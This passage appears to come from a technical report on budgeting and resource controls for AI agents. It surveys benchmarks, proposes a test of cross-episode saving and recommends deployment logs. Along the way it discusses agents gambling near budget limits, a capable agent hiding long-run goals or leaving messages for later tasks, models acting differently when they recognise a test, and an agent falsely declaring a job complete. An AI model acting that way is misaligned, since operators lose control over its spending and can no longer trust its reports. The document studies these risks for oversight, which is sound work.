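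This complicates the case for short spans, because an agent that is nearly out of budget and cares only about the next few steps has the most reason to gamble. One study tested this by giving several language models a coin game. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends when the money runs out. Over three rounds, choosing gold first gives an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver, but over ten rounds silver is the better first choice.

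Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 all chose gold in the three-round game when told to think as long as they needed, and silver in the ten-round game. They chose silver in the three-round game when told to answer quickly. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both games. This pattern suggests that better reasoning can make an agent more likely to exploit limited liability, though the researchers present these results as illustrations and the models are now old.

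The effect should be strongest for agents that trade or spend money, since their losses can exceed their balance. Using up a token allowance doesn't create a debt, but an agent close to its token limit may still rush a risky final step, such as an untested change to a live database, if its reward leaves out what happens after it stops. An advantage of the simplest arrangement is that an agent unaware of the cap can't plan around it in this way.

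### Matching the arrangement to the work

For most metered work, a sensible default is a posted price or task limit, combined with a hard cap. The price directs money to the tasks that benefit most from it, and the cap limits the damage if the price or the agent is wrong. The agent should keep the account itself only when the parts of a job affect one another too closely for the operator to price them separately, and then only for that job.

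| Situation | Arrangement | What the operator should watch |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar tasks with a reliable meter | Price per unit, with a hard cap on the total | Spending compared with the planned schedule |
| Separate customers, each with its own limit | Budget for each task, visible to the agent | Overruns at each limit, especially the tightest |
| Employees who start and supervise each session | Cap per person, covering all tools together | Requests for exceptions and large unspent allowances |
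| Unattended agent that can make paid calls | Hard cap and rate limit, checked before every call | Whether a deliberate attempt to exceed the cap fails |
| Promising task that has reached its limit | Agent forecasts its chance of success, and the operator decides on an extension | Forecasts compared with results |
| Shared stock or lost options with no meter | Overseer's forecast of the harm, charged in the reward | The condition of the stock, and warnings from people affected |
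| One long job whose parts depend on one another | Agent keeps the account for that job, under an outside cap | Purchases the job doesn't need, and anything left running afterwards |
| Very capable agent whose goals the operator can't verify | Short tasks under an outside cap, with no credit, passwords or memory carried over | Attempts to gain access or leave messages for later tasks |

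## Testing whether an agent accounts for cumulative use

All of these arrangements depend on how the agent responds to a price, a limit or a shared balance, and an operator can test that response before relying on it. Published tests cover part of this by measuring how well an agent spreads a budget over the parts of one session or forecasts the resources a single task will use.

### Holding back tools for recurring tasks

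*ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gives an agent a stream of 60 tasks of eight types and lets it build three reusable tools. A tool earns a point for the current task and for every later task of the same type. Three types are common, each making up about 28% of the stream on average, and the other five make up about 3% each. The agent doesn't know which types are common. At least one of the first three tasks is of a rare type, so an agent that builds a tool for every new type wastes at least one tool.

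The same 24 streams come in four versions:

- *Balls.* The agent sees coloured balls and keeps or passes each new colour.
- *Claims.* The agent sees numerical problems and claims a type without writing any code.
- *Code.* To claim a type, the agent must also submit a program that solves it. The program's quality doesn't affect the score, but the agent doesn't know this.
- *Scripts.* The agent writes a working script and reuses it on later problems, and only correct answers count.

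The main measure is *first-sight commitment*, the share of an agent's tools that it committed to the first time it saw a type:

| Model | Balls | Claims | Code | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited for a colour to recur in the ball game but almost never waited when writing scripts. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini are based on few decisions, because it wrote no script at all in 13 of the 24 streams. Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off because the interface Wang and Xu used didn't allow reasoning together with tools.

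A separate score divides the points an agent earned by the points it would have earned from the three most frequent types. It excludes the script version because the result there would also depend on programming skill. Haiku averaged 37.5 of a possible 49.7 points (75%) with balls and 32.7 (66%) with code. Its timing changed almost completely between the two, but its score was only about ten percentage points lower with code.

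Building immediately is also a smaller mistake than the table suggests. Wang and Xu calculate that if every mixture of the eight types is equally likely, waiting for a second appearance earns 37.0 points and building immediately earns 36.7. Waiting does much better on the actual streams, 43.0 to 34.6, because of how the researchers designed them. The same model's very different behavior on the same stream is stronger evidence.

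A follow-up with Haiku added a charge for each tool. At 24 points, hardly any tool could earn back its charge. In the code version, Haiku still took 85 to 100% of its opportunities to build at first sight, compared with 1 to 6% in the ball game. But even in the ball game, it lost 33.4 points on average when it could buy three tools, and it would have lost none by buying nothing. It had responded to the charge by waiting longer before it bought tools.

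Wang and Xu also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ball game with reinforcement learning. First-sight commitment fell from 74% to 6%. The change carried over to coins in a chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to numerical problems, even those that required no code. The model's score rose from 74.8% to 79.6% with balls but fell from 49.2% to 34.8% with claims and from 61.2% to 41.7% with code. This was one attempt on one small model, but it is a reason not to judge a working agent by its answers to an abstract puzzle.

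The researchers suspect that developers cause the problem by training models on unrelated coding tasks with separate rewards, where a tool built for one task doesn't help with the next. This fits the earlier analysis of the training update, but the researchers did not test it. One could test it directly by training two copies of a model on the same coding tasks and letting only one copy keep its tools from task to task.

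### Forecasting the cost of finishing

An agent can't set aside enough for later tasks if it misjudges how much the current one will use. *BAGEN* tests how well five models judge this in four environments: box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repair and a simulated warehouse.

The agent first does the task without any budget constraint. The researchers then replay the record up to each turn and ask the same model how much more it will need. It must answer with a range or declare the task impossible. On a successful run, a range that contains the true remaining cost R scores

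1 − (width of the range)/R,

with a minimum of zero, and a range that misses R scores zero. If 1,000 tokens remain, a forecast of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7 and a forecast of 600 to 900 scores nothing.

*BAGEN* reports a correlation of about 0.35 between success at the tasks and budget awareness. The paper links this number to the accuracy of the ranges in one place and to judgements of feasibility in another, so it is unclear which measure of awareness it refers to. Across the 15 combinations of model and environment with published success rates, success correlates at roughly 0.45 with either measure. With so few combinations, the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Individual cases show that the model with the highest success rate does not always estimate its resource use best. In web research, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most questions correctly (75.8%),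 but Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges contained the actual resource use more often (36.5% versus 23.1%).

The optimism is much clearer. In every environment, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents also underestimated their token use when they forecast it before starting, and that the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

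Although the warnings came late, stopping each run when the model first called it impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved some of these judgements. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the feasibility of the box puzzles correctly 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% after learning from examples. Some of that gain may be trivial, because a small model fails most of these puzzles, so "impossible" is usually the right answer. Two other small models reached 73% and 79% after training, but none of their predicted ranges contained the actual resource use. The share of the Qwen model's ranges that contained it rose from 10.5% to 47% after examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model either called everything impossible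 or gave answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36% of their forecasting reward on another, so an operator should test forecasts on the kind of work the agent will do.

### Several problems, or several budgets

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems and one budget for all of them. They set the budget at 20% or 80% of what each model would normally use on such a set. They also ran every problem separately at several budget levels to find out which problems each model could solve and how much budget it needed. From these results, they calculated the best way to divide the shared budget.

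Without tools, six leading models averaged 1.16 fewer correct answers per set than under this ideal division. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the ideal division relies on only five trial runs per level and so favours problems where the model got lucky. The evidence for an effect of position is stronger. The problems were in random order, yet all six models did worse on the last problem than on the first at both budgets. At the tighter budget, the first problem took 21 to 53% of the tokens that the researchers could attribute to a particular problem, compared with an equal share of 17%.

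*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test by keeping tasks fixed and changing the stated budget. In 115 tasks, the agent could find the answer only with an expensive research tool, and completing the task cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used the tool on none of these tasks when the budget was 202, on one when it was 370 and on three when it was 644. In 72 other tasks, a cheap search was enough, but Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its average spending from 116 to 248 units as the budget grew from 90 to 480, and its use of the expensive tool rose from 1.4% to 19.4% of tasks. Spending more when the budget is larger is therefore weak evidence that an agent manages a budget well.

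### The missing test

All of these experiments measure allocation within one session or episode. No published test appears to let a language-model agent save in one episode for use in another. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's-dilemma test has the right structure, but they used it on small learners. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an even simpler case, a button that gives an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next.

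*When Does Memory Help?*, a 2026 benchmark, has a similar setup in which four to six episodes share one database, but it measures whether the agent remembers facts, not whether it saves resources. Two of its safeguards would also be useful in a test of saving. A *leak check* confirms that the information needed in a later episode isn't already in that episode's prompt or starting files. *Delta scoring* counts a success only if the agent achieves it during the episode being scored. The researchers added delta scoring after agents processed refunds too early, which made later episodes look successful before they began.

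### A test of saving across episodes

The proposed test below uses the hard tasks from the earlier pricing example, in which a quick attempt costs 2 credits and succeeds 20% of the time, and a thorough one costs 10 credits and succeeds 70% of the time. It measures the share of runs in which the agent makes a thorough attempt on the first task.

1. *Measure the trade-off.* Tell the agent which effort to use and record its success rate at each. Drop tasks where the extra effort makes no difference, since they can't show whether the agent is giving anything up.

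2. *Check that the agent can budget.* Put all the tasks in one episode, and vary the balance and the number of tasks separately:

| Balance | Tasks, including this one | Credits per task | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | Thorough |
| 500 | 10 | 50 | Thorough |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | Thorough |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | Quick |

With 100 credits and 50 tasks, a thorough attempt uses credits that could otherwise go to five quick ones. The five quick attempts would yield 1.0 expected successes, compared with 0.7 for the thorough attempt. An agent that reacts only to a low balance will make quick attempts in both rows with 100 credits, while one that reacts only to a long queue will make them in both rows with 50 tasks.

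3. *Separate the episodes.* Keep the balance at 100 and the number of tasks at 50, but start each task in a new session with no memory of the others. Only the account carries over. Change one sentence of the prompt, so that unspent credit either expires, goes to the agent's own later episodes or goes to a different agent. The sentence should be true, and the operator should run the later episodes too.

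4. *Vary the instruction.* Repeat the version with later episodes, telling the agent in some runs to make the credit last and in others to use whatever this task needs.

5. *Offer an investment.* Let the agent pay 5 credits for something that only later episodes can use, such as an index of the files they will search. This checks for gathering resources as well as saving them.

The agent should use its normal tools throughout the test. It may be able to budget in a game with coloured balls but not while writing scripts, so testing it on the game could overstate how well it budgets in its work.

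### What each kind of agent should do

The table gives the expected choice with 100 credits and 50 tasks, for idealised agents that can budget and believe the prompt.

| Who benefits from saving | Indifferent to later episodes | Thrifty by habit | Follows instructions | Has a long-run goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because credit expires | Thorough | Quick | Thorough | Thorough |
| Later tasks in this episode | Quick | Quick | Quick | Quick |
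| The agent's later episodes | Thorough | Quick | Thorough | Quick |
| The same, and told to save | Thorough | Quick | Quick | Quick |
| The same, and told to spend | Thorough | Quick | Thorough | Quick, unless it obeys |
| A different agent | Thorough | Quick | Thorough | Depends on whose results it values |

The row where credit expires tests whether the agent saves out of habit, and the row for later tasks in the same episode tests its competence. An agent that makes thorough attempts in the same-episode row either can't budget or isn't trying to, so its thorough attempts in the other rows aren't evidence about its goals.

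Some pairs of agents will behave the same way however many runs are done. An instruction follower may take the shared account as a hint that the operator wants the credit to last. It will then save for later episodes and stop saving when told to spend, like an agent that has a long-run goal but obeys direct orders. An on-episode reward-seeker that treats the whole contract as one episode will also save, while an agent that hides its long-run goal will look indifferent to later episodes.

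The test therefore predicts resource use better than it reveals motives. If the agent makes thorough attempts even when saving would benefit its own later episodes, the operator needs to put a price or a cap on resource use, whatever the agent's reason. If the agent saves without being asked, the operator should find out whether it also makes the investment in step 5 and whether it stops saving when told to.

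### How many runs

Suppose the agent makes a thorough attempt in 70% of runs when credit expires, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 50% when later episodes benefit. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93.

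The 0.6 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for 5% significance and 80% power. The six rows of the table would take 558 runs.

Detecting a smaller fall, from 70% to 60%, takes 356 runs per condition. Comparing five rows with the one where credit expires gives five chances of a false alarm. Testing each comparison at the 1% significance level instead of 5% compensates for this, but raises the runs needed per condition from 93 to 139. To show that an instruction changes the agent's response, the operator has to compare the change in the rate without the instruction to the change with it. If the rate falls from 70% to 50% without the instruction but stays at 70% with it, this takes about 173 runs in each of four conditions.

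A run here is a separate episode, or a separate series if the tasks share one. Sixty choices in one stream are not independent results, so Wang and Xu calculated their uncertainty from whole streams. Using 93 different tasks once in each condition is also better than repeating a few tasks many times, because the result should apply to more than those few.

Counting tokens can reveal smaller changes in effort than counting thorough attempts, but token counts are noisy. When Bai and colleagues ran the same coding problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. If the logarithm of token use is normally distributed, detecting a 20% reduction with that much variation takes about 36 runs per condition, and detecting a 10% reduction takes about 160.

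### How the test can mislead

The agent may recognise the test and might then save resources to please a grader. Its reasoning may not reveal this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found that at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. But the models' internal activations could be used to tell test questions from real users' messages better than chance. The differences in activations may partly reflect topic and style, since benchmark questions rarely resemble ordinary chats.

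The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. None of this work concerns spending. The best protection is to repeat the main comparison on ordinary work, with real differences in the allowance, and see whether the result holds.

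*The agent may not believe the stated budget, or may ignore it.* In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, a live counter showed coding agents how much of a 50,000-token budget remained. In more than 14,000 messages, the agents never mentioned it, and their token use and success rate did not change noticeably. Telling them that their score would fall with every token they used made no difference. They had a tool for requesting more budget but never used it in over 5,000 turns.

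Ramp sells spending controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that a similar display of remaining tool calls improved results in customer-service tasks as well as web search. The studies used different models, tasks and resources, so operators have to test their own agents. Asking an agent for its balance after a run shows whether it noticed the number. An enforced stop in a practice session gives it evidence that the limit is real.

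Højmark and colleagues warn that models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. Their two-copy method is a stronger remedy for a developer who can train the model. The developer could train one copy on documents stating that unspent credit carries over and the other on documents stating that it expires.

A prompt's wording can affect an agent's decision as much as the agent's beliefs do. When Ramp had an agent decide at its limit whether to continue, the agent approved additional spending 97% of the time if approval was the default and 79% of the time if the prompt presented the options neutrally. That difference is almost as large as the one the 93 runs are meant to detect, so the prompts should be identical apart from the sentence being tested.

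An agent may use few tokens only because it failed at its task. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an agent with a budget of 5 million tokens and a file of several million items to process. Its reading tool cut the file short and displayed a warning, which the agent overlooked. The agent concluded that there were only 49 items, answered those, and declared the job complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A test that counted only tokens would have rated the agent extremely economical.

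GPT-5.4 had a milder form of this problem in experiments by Wu and colleagues. It spent the least of the three models they compared in the same setting, but the most per success, because it often gave up or answered without searching. Evaluators should therefore report success rates alongside spending. If an agent still spends little when told to use whatever the task needs, and fails tasks that it solved in step 1, it is stopping too early rather than saving.

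### What to log in deployment

A useful log lets the operator reconstruct what the agent knew each time it spent something. For every task, it should contain:

- the balance, limit or price that the agent could see, the number of tasks waiting, and the exact instructions
- input tokens, output tokens, paid calls and machine time as separate entries
- the result, including abandoned and partly finished work
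- the agent's forecasts of what it still needs, for comparison with what it used
- requests for more budget, and anything that remains afterwards, such as running machines, notes, passwords or files for later tasks
- repeated views and edits of the same file, which Bai and colleagues found were much more common in the most expensive runs of a task

With these records, the operator can compare similar tasks that the agent did at different balances. These comparisons can mislead, because the balance is usually lowest at the end of the month, when the work may also be different. Comparing the days just before and after a refill is more informative, since the balance jumps while the work stays much the same. Better still, the operator can randomly assign different allowances to similar tasks, within a range that does no harm. This repeats part of the test on real work.
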